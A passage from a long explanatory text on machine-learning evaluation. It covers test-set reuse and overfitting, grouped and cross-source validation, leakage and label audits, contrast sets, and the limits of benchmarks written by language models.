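If a field has only one test set, every team uses it, and each team can learn from earlier scores. In theory this can inflate scores badly. Suppose somebody submits 100 sets of random guesses for the 400 lung scans and receives a score for each set. Some sets score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. Reversing every answer in the sets that scored below 50% leaves 100 sets that are nearly all slightly better than chance on these scans. A majority vote among them would get about 65% of these scans right, but would do no better than chance on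 new ones.

The danger comes from the feedback. If researchers design $t$ models without seeing any scores and then test them all on $N$ examples, the luckiest model's score exceeds its true accuracy by an amount that grows roughly like the first expression below. If they see the earlier scores before designing each new model, it can grow like the second, as Dehghani and colleagues explain:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{t}{N}}$$

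With 100 models and 10,000 test examples, and ignoring constant factors, these come to about 2 and 10 percentage points.

Results from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, seemed to confirm the fear of overfitting, meaning that entries adapt to the examples used to test them. Kaggle scores every entry on a public part of the test set during the competition and on a private part at the end. In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* described frequent gaps between the two scores as clear evidence of overfitting to the public part.

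*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions. Even among the best entries, any overfitting typically amounted to less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had small test sets or a non-random split between public and private data. In one contest on brain recordings, for example, the organisers used different people for the two parts.

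The newest evidence comes from *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, in which Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets. For each of eight architectures per dataset, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and picked the best one, first by its score on separate validation data and then by its score on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data. The last column shows how many points of test accuracy they gained by picking on the test set, averaged over the eight architectures.

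| Dataset | Task | Examples available | Gain from tuning on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classify tiny pictures | 60,000 | 0.1 |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 9,594 | 0.6 |
| MRPC | Recognise paraphrases | 4,076 | 1.3 |
| MNIST-1D | Classify artificial signals | 4,000 | 1.1 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text follows from another | 2,767 | 1.8 |

In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset, the gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was tuned this way, the ranking stayed the same on three datasets, and on the other two a single pair of nearly tied models swapped places. When one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, it moved up the ranking in 18 of 40 cases. Fregonara and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to compare models if all of them were tuned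 on the test set, but not if only some were.

Trying thirty random settings is mild tuning, and years of work by researchers who study each other's results could do more damage. But tuning often does no harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 60% of the automated tuning runs it analysed never switched to settings that looked better during tuning but did worse on new data.

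This evidence is less reassuring for specialised fields than for large benchmarks. The gain in the table tends to be larger on smaller datasets (though the datasets differ in other ways too), and small test sets were one of the main causes of problems on Kaggle. Dehghani and colleagues also cite evidence that having many classes makes it harder to overfit a test set by reusing it. The lung dataset has two classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, and its 400 test scans would do little to prevent scores from being inflated by a point or two, which could account for much of the classifier's 3-point lead over its rival.

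The Kaggle comparison also measures only one kind of adaptation. Public and private examples normally come from the same source, so a method that exploits a peculiarity of that source does well on both. The detector of AI-written text that relied on paragraph counts would pass this comparison. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that differences between data sources may be a more pressing problem than reusing test sets.

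### When every model does badly

One dataset can also lead researchers to conclude too much from failure. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 used a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years. Participants had to predict six outcomes for the children at age 15, such as their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. The organisers received 160 submissions and scored them by

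$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent losing a job.

It is tempting to conclude that nobody can predict how a child's life will turn out. To see what that requires, let $X$ be the information in the survey, $Z$ everything relevant that the survey missed, and $f$ the best submitted model. Its expected squared error has three parts:

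$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X, Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] \,\big|\, X\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] - f(X))^2\big]$$

The first term is the error that would remain even with complete information. The second comes from what the survey didn't measure, and the third from the model not making the best possible use of the survey. A low score shows only that the sum is large. The claim that "life outcomes are unpredictable" is about the first term alone, so it requires evidence that the other two are small.

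For this step to be justified, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the submitted models must be varied enough and the training data large enough to rule out the third term. The 160 submissions covered most of the available approaches, but they all learned from the same 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that no familiar method does well on this dataset, but much weaker evidence about how well models could do with a larger one.

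The second term can be ruled out only if the survey recorded what matters. Later research suggests that it did not. Lundberg and colleagues (2024), whose work Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, interviewed 40 of the families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some survey answers were wrong or too coarse. The survey also did not cover some influences, such as the people outside one girl's immediate family who had helped her do better than predicted. Other influences could not have been included because they happened after the survey's last interview.

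The claim also has to hold for other datasets and other outcomes. Most studies of outcomes such as reoffending or long-term unemployment also report modest accuracy, which supports the claim. But a study of people in their forties predicted hourly wages with an $R^2$ of 0.53, and adolescence may be unusually volatile. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept a narrower conclusion that, with the data researchers typically have, predictions of many individual life outcomes will probably be better than chance but poor overall, especially for young people from marginalised groups.

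In the glaucoma experiments described earlier, standard networks failed in a similar way on G1020. If that had been the only public dataset, researchers might have concluded that such networks cannot detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye, although the same architectures did far better on the other three datasets.

### The case for publishing results from one dataset

Results on a single dataset are still worth publishing, because a shared dataset makes comparison possible, and fields without one have suffered. Before the US government released its FERET collection of face photographs in the 1990s, few developers of face recognition algorithms reported results on common images. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* quotes NIST's conclusion that there had been "no method to make informed comparisons among various algorithms". Shared tests also sped up work on speech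 and translation, where researchers who had been getting new results twice a year could evaluate an experiment every hour.

In *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) found that studies on automating code review still seldom reuse each other's datasets. The 24 studies they examined used 48 combinations of task and scoring measure, 22 of which appeared in only one paper. They also built two simple models from easily understood features of the code, and these matched or beat some of the more complex ones. A shared dataset with a simple baseline would have shown this sooner, even if the data came from a single source.

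If reviewers rejected every paper that used only one dataset, nobody could publish the first results on a rare disease or a neglected language before a second dataset existed. Teams with money and hospital partners would also gain a further advantage over those without. The rule might not produce better evidence either, because most of the external tests in the brain tumour review only replaced one public benchmark with another, and a strict requirement would encourage more tests of that kind.

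These are good reasons to publish a result from one dataset, but they give no reason to think the score will hold on others. The FERET argument is about comparing algorithms on the same images, and the argument about neglected tasks is about allowing research to begin. Reviewers can therefore accept the study and still object to the scope of its claim.

The NeurIPS conference makes this distinction in its mandatory author checklist, reprinted in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026). Claims should "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". Authors may mention a more ambitious goal as motivation if they make clear that they have not reached it. The rule does not require a second dataset, so the lung team could satisfy it by limiting its claim to the first hospital.

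However, authors answer the checklist themselves, and a team that believes its general claim will answer yes in good faith. Narrow claims also make a paper less likely to be accepted if reviewers find them less interesting. A conference that wants authors to state the limits of their results has to be willing to accept papers whose abstracts do so.

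## What can be learned when only one dataset exists?

A random split makes poor use of a dataset. In medical data, for example, it puts patients from every ward, scanner and month in both the training and test sets, so the test includes no unfamiliar wards, scanners or months. Researchers with only one dataset can learn more from it by holding out whole groups of cases, hiding part of the input, editing the examples or checking the labels.

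### Holding out whole groups

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to decide what will be new when people use the model, and to hold out that unit. If the model will be used on new patients, all of a patient's scans belong on the same side of the split. If it will be used in new clinics, the same applies to all of a clinic's scans. Repeating a random split of the scans many times makes the result more stable, but it still doesn't measure how well the model works on new patients or in new clinics.

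A model can score well on a random split by recognising individuals. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) simulated measurements that differed between people but were unrelated to diagnosis. When each person had records in both the training and test sets, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.89. To detect the problem, the researchers shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's records the same diagnosis, and retrained the classifier. The AUC was no better with the real diagnoses than with the shuffled ones.

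Suppose a dataset has 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 from each of five clinics. A team first runs ordinary five-fold cross-validation. It randomly divides the X-rays into five equal parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. It then runs a grouped split, which follows the same steps but uses the five clinics as the parts. Both procedures train on 800 X-rays each time, so the amount of training data cannot explain a difference in their results.

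| Clinic | Patients with the disease | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, clinic held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| B | 70% | 87% | 82% |
| C | 50% | 86% | 79% |
| D | 30% | 85% | 76% |
| E | 20% | 84% | 60% |
| All | 50% | 86% | 76% |

The 86% is an estimate for new patients at these five clinics, and the 76% is an estimate for patients at a new clinic. The second figure is much less certain than 1,000 X-rays would suggest, because for a claim about new clinics the team has only five independent units. If $\bar a$ is the average accuracy over $k$ clinics and $s$ is their standard deviation, a rough 95% prediction interval for one more clinic is

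$$\bar a \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

With five clinics, $t$ is 2.78 and $s$ is 9.4 points, so the range runs from 48%, which is no better than guessing, to 104%. The impossible upper limit shows how rough the formula is with so few clinics.

The team can also use the spread to decide where to look. With 200 X-rays per clinic, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, and clinics A to D differ by about that much. Nearly all the real variation therefore comes from clinic E, where the model caught 32 of the 40 ill patients but cleared only 88 of the 160 healthy ones. Suppose clinic E takes all its X-rays with the patient lying down, while the others do so only with patients too weak to stand. The model may have learned to treat that posture as a sign of disease. The team can check this using the other clinics' X-rays of patients who were lying down but did not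 have the disease.

### What happens to real scores

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, made this comparison with 21,395 patients from seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. Their models predicted which of 21 pathogens a patient with a respiratory infection carried, from facts such as age, occupation and the date of the visit. The mean AUC was 0.770 with a random split and 0.684 (range 0.618 to 0.736) when they held out each hospital in turn. The models tested on held-out hospitals had slightly more training data than the model tested on the random split.

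Some of the gap may arise because the AUC on a random test set also compares patients from different hospitals, so a model scores higher if its predictions reflect which hospitals see more of a pathogen. The AUC on a held-out hospital compares only patients within that hospital. Calculating the random-split AUC separately for each hospital, as in the table of five clinics, would remove this difference.

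The effect of grouping varies widely. For leukaemia images, *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.920 with random splits and 0.880 when all of a patient's images stayed on one side of the split. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a study of human movement in which splitting by participant lowered reported performance from 0.91 to 0.66. But in *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), the mean AUC over 30 runs was 0.913 with random splits and 0.903 when all image patches from one scene stayed together. The random split scored higher in only 20 of the 30 runs, so a team that ran each split once could easily have seen the opposite.

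The choice of measure can exaggerate the loss in performance. *A Source-Aware and Physically Interpretable Data-Driven Framework* predicts the energy needed to crack asphalt, using data compiled from earlier publications. Holding out groups of publications gave an average $R^2$ of −0.9, and holding out one at a time gave −5.4, both worse than predicting the mean. Yet the typical error rose only from 0.27 to 0.34 kJ/m². $R^2$ divides the error by the variation in the test data, so it can fall sharply when a single source contains very similar samples.

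Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested whether a grouped split correctly predicts performance on a new source. They took 103,438 heart recordings from five sources and set one source aside. Using only the other four, they estimated a classifier's AUC on a new source, then compared the estimate with its actual AUC on the one set aside. They repeated this for every source and for four algorithms. Random folds overestimated the AUC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, while holding out one of the four sources at a time gave average errors between −0.03 and 0.004.

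Individual estimates were still often wrong. Switching from random to grouped folds reduced the typical size of the error only from 0.048 to 0.045 for one of the neural networks, but from 0.076 to 0.026 for XGBoost. A grouped split removes most of the optimism, but with only a few groups it cannot make the estimate precise.

When a dataset does not record where its examples came from, researchers can group the examples by similarity and keep each group on one side of the split. *Refnd* (2026) does this for peptides (short chains of amino acids). Language datasets may need grouping by subject matter. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a dataset with several questions about each scientist, where a random split puts questions about the same scientist on both sides.

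### Internal-external cross-validation

Researchers who build clinical prediction models call the group-by-group procedure internal-external cross-validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, describe these steps:

1. Build the model on all the data.
2. Leave out one cluster, such as a hospital or region, and repeat every step of the model building on the rest.
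3. Test the resulting model on the cluster left out, with confidence intervals.
4. Repeat until each cluster has been left out once.
5. Combine the results with a meta-analysis, which separates chance from real differences between clusters.

The model from step 1 is the one to be used in practice. Nobody has tested that exact model on unseen data, but the other steps show how well the same method performs on clusters left out of training. Collins and colleagues prefer this to setting aside part of the data once, which leaves less data for training and only a small test set. A single split also tempts researchers to redo the split until they get a good result.

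One example is a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will get worse, built on data from 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. A result like this from one dataset is meaningful evidence that a model works across a country, at least while patients, treatment and record-keeping stay much the same.

A model can have other problems even when its AUC is similar across hospitals. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports a combined AUC of 0.82, with no detectable variation between hospitals. But the hospitals did vary in whether the predicted risks were too high or too low overall, with an $I^2$ of 83%. Much of this variation came from one hospital with few patients, so it may be due to chance, but the AUC alone would not have shown it.

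If the team with five clinics tunes its model by trying thirty settings and keeping the one with the best held-out accuracy, that accuracy is no longer a fair estimate. For each held-out clinic, the team should instead choose the settings by cross-validation among the other four.

Data can also be split by date. A team trains on cases up to the end of one year, tests on the next year, then moves the boundary forward and repeats. This shows whether performance declines as patients, equipment or treatment change. It also prevents a model from training on data later than the test cases. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) warns that this can happen with random splits of time series. Collins and colleagues advise against a single split by date when building a model, because training on the older data gives an outdated model and training on the newer data leaves only older data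 for testing. Their objection is weaker if the team uses the date splits only as a check and trains the final model on every year.

### Hiding part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on data from which researchers have removed the part the task should require, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray. They then compare its score with guessing. For the five clinics, the simplest such baseline uses only the clinic's name. If it always gives the more common answer for each clinic, it is right 70% of the time. The 86% from the random split is less impressive compared with 70% than with the 50% expected from guessing.

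Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, applied this to benchmarks with questions about pictures and videos. They gave a language model, Qwen2-7B, only the text of the questions and answer options. It scored 24.7% on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos. When they trained it on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, in rotation, its score rose to 42.7%. It could exploit regularities in the answers, such as 2 being the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions.

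Training did not help Qwen2-7B on MMMU, a benchmark that requires a lot of academic knowledge. The model scored 34.2% before training and 33.6% after. However, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, presumably using knowledge from its original training. Researchers therefore need to run both a ready-made model and one trained on the dataset, because each can reveal a weakness that the other does not.

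Brown and colleagues also produced a version of VSI-Bench without the most predictable questions, which were 54% of the total. The score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with video, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average.

A high baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't show that a particular model uses it. Some of the information behind the baseline may also be legitimate evidence for a diagnosis. In the Sichuan data, seven features describing the date of the visit were enough for an AUC of 0.689, but respiratory infections are seasonal and a doctor would consider the date too. A low baseline doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because the baseline test can remove them. For example, blacking out the lungs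 would also remove any chest drain that a model had learned to rely on.

### Duplicates and leaks

A leakage audit checks whether test examples influenced training. The easiest step is to look for identical examples in the training and test sets. The auditor then looks for near-copies, and for examples from the same person or recording session in both sets. Finally, the auditor checks how the data was prepared. Lones lists common mistakes such as scaling variables with averages from the whole dataset, selecting features before the split, and making altered copies of examples before setting the test data aside.

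Even heavily used datasets can fail such an audit. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken et al., 2026) examined the 128 datasets now in the UCR archive of time series. In 41 of them, the test set was not independent of the training set. Seventeen of these had identical series in both sets. In PowerCons, a dataset of electricity use, this affected 67 of the 180 test series. In the other 24, the split handled people or recording sessions wrongly. Another 65 datasets lacked enough information to check, so the true number may be higher.

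Swelam and colleagues also traced where the labels came from. One experiment recorded the airway pressure of pigs to find out whether it could reveal bleeding, but the task in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs a recording came from. A high score on that dataset is not evidence that a model can detect bleeding, however clean the split is. The correct split is also different, because a model that identifies known pigs should be tested on new recordings of the same pigs, not on new pigs.

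Automated checks can miss leaks. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leaks, includes a test that shuffles the outcomes to see whether a model's score could be due to chance. In simulations with an artificial link between the outcome and the laboratory batch, the test usually detected the link. When each test fold came from a single batch, however, it did so in only 2% of runs, because there were no differences between batches within a fold.

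### Editing the examples

A contrast set shows more directly whether a model uses the right information. Someone who knows the task takes a sample of test examples and edits each one just enough to change the correct answer. In a radiology report, "a new nodule" might become "no new nodule". A model that ignores the edited words gives both versions the same answer, so on a yes-or-no question it gets exactly one of each pair right and scores 50%, however well it did on the original test.

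For a deception detector, the edit could keep the statement and change the facts the speaker was given, so that a true statement becomes a lie. Scans are harder to edit convincingly. Scans of the same patient before and after recovery are a close substitute, though treatment may leave other traces. Contrast sets also test only the differences their writers thought of.

Other edits, such as rephrasing a question, changing the numbers in a sum and recalculating the answer, or lowering the resolution of a scan, should not affect the model's ability to answer. A model that memorised the original sum will fail on the new one. Artificial changes to images are a less certain guide to how a model would perform on images from another hospital's scanner. In the glaucoma experiments described earlier, matching the colours of the photographs recovered only about a quarter of the drop in performance,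 so altering colours probably reproduces only part of the effect of changing the source.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combined such variations with repeated runs. Its benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

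If a model answers question $j$ correctly in $c_j$ of its six attempts, its score for a family is the chance that four attempts drawn at random for each of the four questions are all correct:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

This is a strict measure. A single wrong answer among the 24 attempts lowers the score for the family from 1 to 1/3.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Most of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that always got the same 97% of questions right and the rest wrong, with its failures scattered at random over the families, would get all four questions right in only about 89% of families, because $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$. Over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model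 got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

Testing each skill with several variants of a question helps distinguish a model that lacks the skill from one that fails only a particular question, which one question per skill could not do. When any of the 12 best models gave a wrong answer in a family, it usually had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Failing one question was therefore weak evidence that a model lacked the skill. An edit that looks harmless can also make a question much harder for nearly every model. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers.

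In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, instead of responding to the detail that had changed. These percentages don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel got wrong.

### Checking the labels

A team can audit labels by drawing a random sample of cases and asking two specialists to label them without seeing the existing label or the model's answer. A third specialist settles disagreements. If 5 of 100 existing labels are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 2% to 11%. A perfect model would then score between about 89% and 98%, because it would disagree with every wrong label.

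The error rate also helps with interpreting the model's own score. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels in a two-class dataset is wrong. If the model's true accuracy is $a$ and its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, its expected score is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $e = 0.05$, a score of 86% corresponds to a true accuracy of 90%. But if the model reproduces every labelling error, its true accuracy is only 81%. To find out which figure is closer, the team can check how often the model agrees with the labels that the specialists rejected.

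An audit has to include answers that the grader marked correct. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to review the answers marked wrong in their benchmark, and it flagged about 3% as possibly correct. Such a review can only raise scores, because it leaves out wrong answers that the grader accepted. Their earlier checks on the questions had a much larger effect, removing 115 of 251 families because of problems such as ambiguous wording, incorrect reference answers or variants that had changed the task.

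Human performance is often used to estimate the best achievable score, but the estimate can be too low. Single raters correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final benchmark, and the reviewer attributed all their mistakes to the raters rather than the questions. The best models scored higher. Relabelling can't help if the examples lack the information needed for the task, as may be true of the glaucoma dataset G1020.

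### What all the examples have in common

A grouped split can only test differences between the groups in the dataset. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an example from computer security. When a random split put related network traffic from one recording session in both the training and test sets, the detector caught up to 14 percentage points more attacks than when whole sessions stayed together. But when the detector could use timestamps, it caught more than 99% of attacks with either split. The timestamps identified attacks across all the sessions, so holding out a session did not expose the shortcut. A partial-input baseline would expose it, but only if researchers thought to test the timestamps alone.

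Hu and colleagues call their hospital-by-hospital test "quasi-external" because all seven hospitals are in one province and share a testing protocol and a study period. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models that predict heart disease, warns that leaving out one centre at a time does not guarantee that a model will work in settings or populations absent from the dataset.

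If all five clinics in the example use the same make of X-ray machine, the accuracy on each held-out clinic will be the same whether or not the model depends on that machine. The label audit and the search for duplicates will not reveal the dependence either. Editing the images might reveal it, but the team would have to guess what another machine's images look like.

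## How can a second source be found or made, and how should several be analysed?

A few hundred scans from a second hospital would replace that guess with a measurement. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of 1,000 held-out scans from its own hospital and on 70% of 200 scans from another. The standard error of the difference depends on both samples:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

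The drop of 10 points therefore has a 95% margin of about 7 points, which puts the true drop between 3 and 17 points. The team can be fairly sure that accuracy falls, but it doesn't know whether the fall is slight or severe.

If the classifier had scored 75% at the second hospital, the margin would have been 6.5 points, and the 5-point drop could have been due to chance. A test of this size detects a true drop of 10 points about four times in five, but a true drop of 5 points only about one time in three. Detecting a 5-point drop four times in five would take about 1,200 external scans. Adding internal scans would hardly help, because the 200 external ones account for 87% of the variance in the difference.

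So 200 well-chosen examples can expose a large drop but not a small one, and they come from only one new hospital. If two new hospitals are willing to help, the team will usually learn more by taking 100 scans from each than 200 from one, for the same reason that splitting items between datasets raised reliability earlier.

### Choosing the examples

The new examples need to come from a different origin, and datasets with different names can share one. For their study of heart recordings, Leinonen and colleagues counted eight public databases as five sources because some had a shared origin. They left out a ninth database. It had 74 half-hour recordings, far longer than those in the other databases, and only 21 of the 74 had any of the diagnoses under study.

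The team should take consecutive cases from the new source or draw them at random. A doctor who picks 200 scans from memory will tend to pick clear ones. The second hospital may also have a higher share of sick patients, which can change accuracy by itself, so the team should report results separately for scans with and without disease. With 100 of each, a score of 70% on either group has a margin of error of 9 percentage points.

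The second source's labels should follow the same rules as the first's, but matching two sets of rules can be hard. In the heart study, four of the sources used one coding system and the fifth used another, and two cardiologists helped to match them. For example, the researchers merged the fifth source's separate codes for atrial fibrillation with a fast or a slow heart rate. The fifth source had no code for sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm. The researchers assigned that label to every normal recording and used a statistical model, trained on the other sources, to predict whether it applied to each abnormal one. For this label, a test on the fifth source therefore partly measures agreement with that model's predictions.

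Because the lung team has only 200 scans, it would be simpler for its own radiologists to relabel them all. This would take about ten hours at three minutes per scan. The team can then score the classifier against both the new labels and the second hospital's own labels. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the drop comes from labelling. A hospital that wants to use the classifier will care more about the score against its own labels.

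Nobody on the team should see the external results until the model is final, including its threshold and image preparation. If the team changes the model in response to the results, those 200 scans become tuning data, and the team needs new scans for the external test.

In one experiment, the AI agent that led on visible data fell behind on hidden data. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent three hours and a limited budget to build a cheap test that would score language models as 14 established benchmarks do. The agents could see reference scores for six of the benchmarks, while the other eight stayed hidden until the tests were final. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 built the test that best matched the visible benchmarks, at 23.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, but it came fourth on the hidden ones. Grok 4.7 moved from fourth on the visible benchmarks to first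 on the hidden ones, at 26.1. Each agent made only one attempt, and the two groups of benchmarks differ in content, so the change in ranking may not be due to tuning to the visible scores.

### Borrowed and private data

If no second dataset exists for a task, a team can use one from a related task. The lung team could retrain its method and the rival methods on scans of a different lung disease, which would test the methods but not the trained classifier. Researchers in fields with rich records can also generate extra tasks at random, as in the hospital study described earlier, but those tasks used the same patients and so added no new source.

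A team could also train on the related task and test on its own task. In *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) tried this with models that rate argument strength. People disagree a lot about how strong an argument is, whereas the related tasks of spotting arguments and evidence have large datasets and more consistent labels. Fromm and colleagues concluded that argument quality was among the harder of these tasks, although training on it could improve results on the others. A related task is therefore a doubtful substitute when the original task is harder or more subjective.

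Private data offer a more direct test. A hospital that can't release its scans may still be able to run the classifier on them on site and return the score. The developers can't tune on these scans, which are also unlikely to be in any public training collection. But outsiders can't check the labels, look for duplicates or see which patients the hospital left out. The hospital and the developers should therefore agree on the labelling rules, exclusions and measures before the test, and the hospital should return counts of each kind of error as well as the overall score. It should also limit the number of attempts, to prevent the overfitting through feedback described earlier.

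### Leaving out one source at a time

A team that already has several sources can hold out each one in turn for testing. Leinonen and colleagues compared this design with ordinary cross-validation on a single source. For the single-source case, they trained four algorithms on each of the five heart datasets, estimated performance by cross-validation, and then tested the models on the other four. The cross-validation estimates were too high on average for 19 of the 20 combinations of algorithm and training source, in one case by 0.13 in AUC.

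As described earlier, leaving out one source at a time removed most of this optimism. In theory, the estimates should be slightly too low, because each tested model learns from one fewer source than the final model. They are also noisy, and for three of the four algorithms the errors varied more between held-out sources than between random folds.

The result also depends on how different the held-out source is. Fromm and colleagues applied the design to four datasets of arguments with strength ratings. The last two columns give the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

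| Tested on | Origin of the arguments | What annotators judged | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg | Debate website | How convincing | 0.190 | 0.233 |
| SwanRank | Debate website | How easy to interpret | 0.475 | 0.491 |
| IBM-ArgQ | Crowd contributors | Whether to recommend | 0.342 | 0.384 |
| IBM-Rank | Crowd contributors | Whether to recommend | 0.481 | 0.465 |

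In three cases out of four, models trained on the other three datasets did at least as well on the left-out dataset as models trained on that dataset. Every dataset in the table has a partner of the same origin, which stayed in the training data when the dataset was left out. The shared origin may explain why transfer looks better here than in the glaucoma experiments, where pooled training did not help on average.

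How well a model does on a second dataset depends greatly on which dataset it was trained on. A model trained only on IBM-ArgQ had a correlation of 0.389 on IBM-Rank, while one trained only on SwanRank, which is about the same size, had a correlation of 0.080. To estimate performance on a new kind of source, the researchers would have had to leave both crowd-written datasets, IBM-ArgQ and IBM-Rank, out of training at the same time.

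The same experiment gives some evidence that models can transfer between datasets with different labelling rules. A model trained on about 1,000 arguments rated for how convincing they were had a correlation of 0.425 on SwanRank, whose annotators judged something else, compared with 0.475 for a model trained on SwanRank itself. Fromm and colleagues conclude that the different notions of quality do not contradict each other. However, no two of these datasets share a labelling rule but differ in origin, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

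### Tests written by language models

A language model can write hundreds of test questions in an afternoon, so it is a tempting substitute for a second dataset. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole process of building a benchmark. A user describes what to test, and AI agents divide the goal into subtasks, search for existing datasets with suitable material, and write new questions around that material. The system then checks each question and repairs or rejects faulty ones. It can also run a model on the finished benchmark and use the model's mistakes to guide a new round of questions.

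The researchers used the system to build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, on tasks such as reasoning about artworks and following one speaker in a noisy conversation. Human reviewers, with help from the OpenAI model GPT-6.1-Sol, judged 98.2% of the items correct. Two reviewers also examined 50 items from each benchmark, and for 99.6% of those items, both agreed that the question tested the intended ability.

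These are good figures, but even a small share of faulty items matters when models score close to 100%. In the geography benchmark, seven of the 200 items (3.5%) were faulty. GPT-6.1-Sol and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash each differed from the reference answer on only three items, so each must have given the reference answer on at least four of the faulty ones.

The system takes its pictures and sounds from existing datasets, so the new items are not a new data source. In comparisons on six benchmarks, models that had scored between 80% and 100% on the original task scored 6 to 73 points lower on new items made from the same material. The harder task can support the conceptualisation inference by testing an ability in another way, but it gives no evidence about pictures from elsewhere. The lung team would have the same problem, since new questions about its existing scans would still be about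 one hospital's patients.

The questions may also not be independent of the models they test. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote the questions, helped people check the answers, and was one of two AI judges of quality. It then came first or joint first on six of the seven benchmarks that use images and text. This could be because it is the strongest model in the comparison or because it has an advantage on its own questions, and these results can't separate the two explanations. The mistakes of one Qwen model guided the later rounds of all seven benchmarks, so the questions may be especially hard for that model and related ones.

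### Do models do better on questions they wrote?

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested this directly with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, mostly in languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated all the texts, and the researchers compared how each model ranked itself with how the other two ranked it:

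$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o \neq i} \theta_{i,o}$$

Here $\theta_{i,o}$ is the average rank of model $i$, from 1 (best) to 3, on the benchmark that model $o$ created, and $|M|$ is the number of models. A negative value means that a model ranks better on its own benchmark than on those created by its peers.

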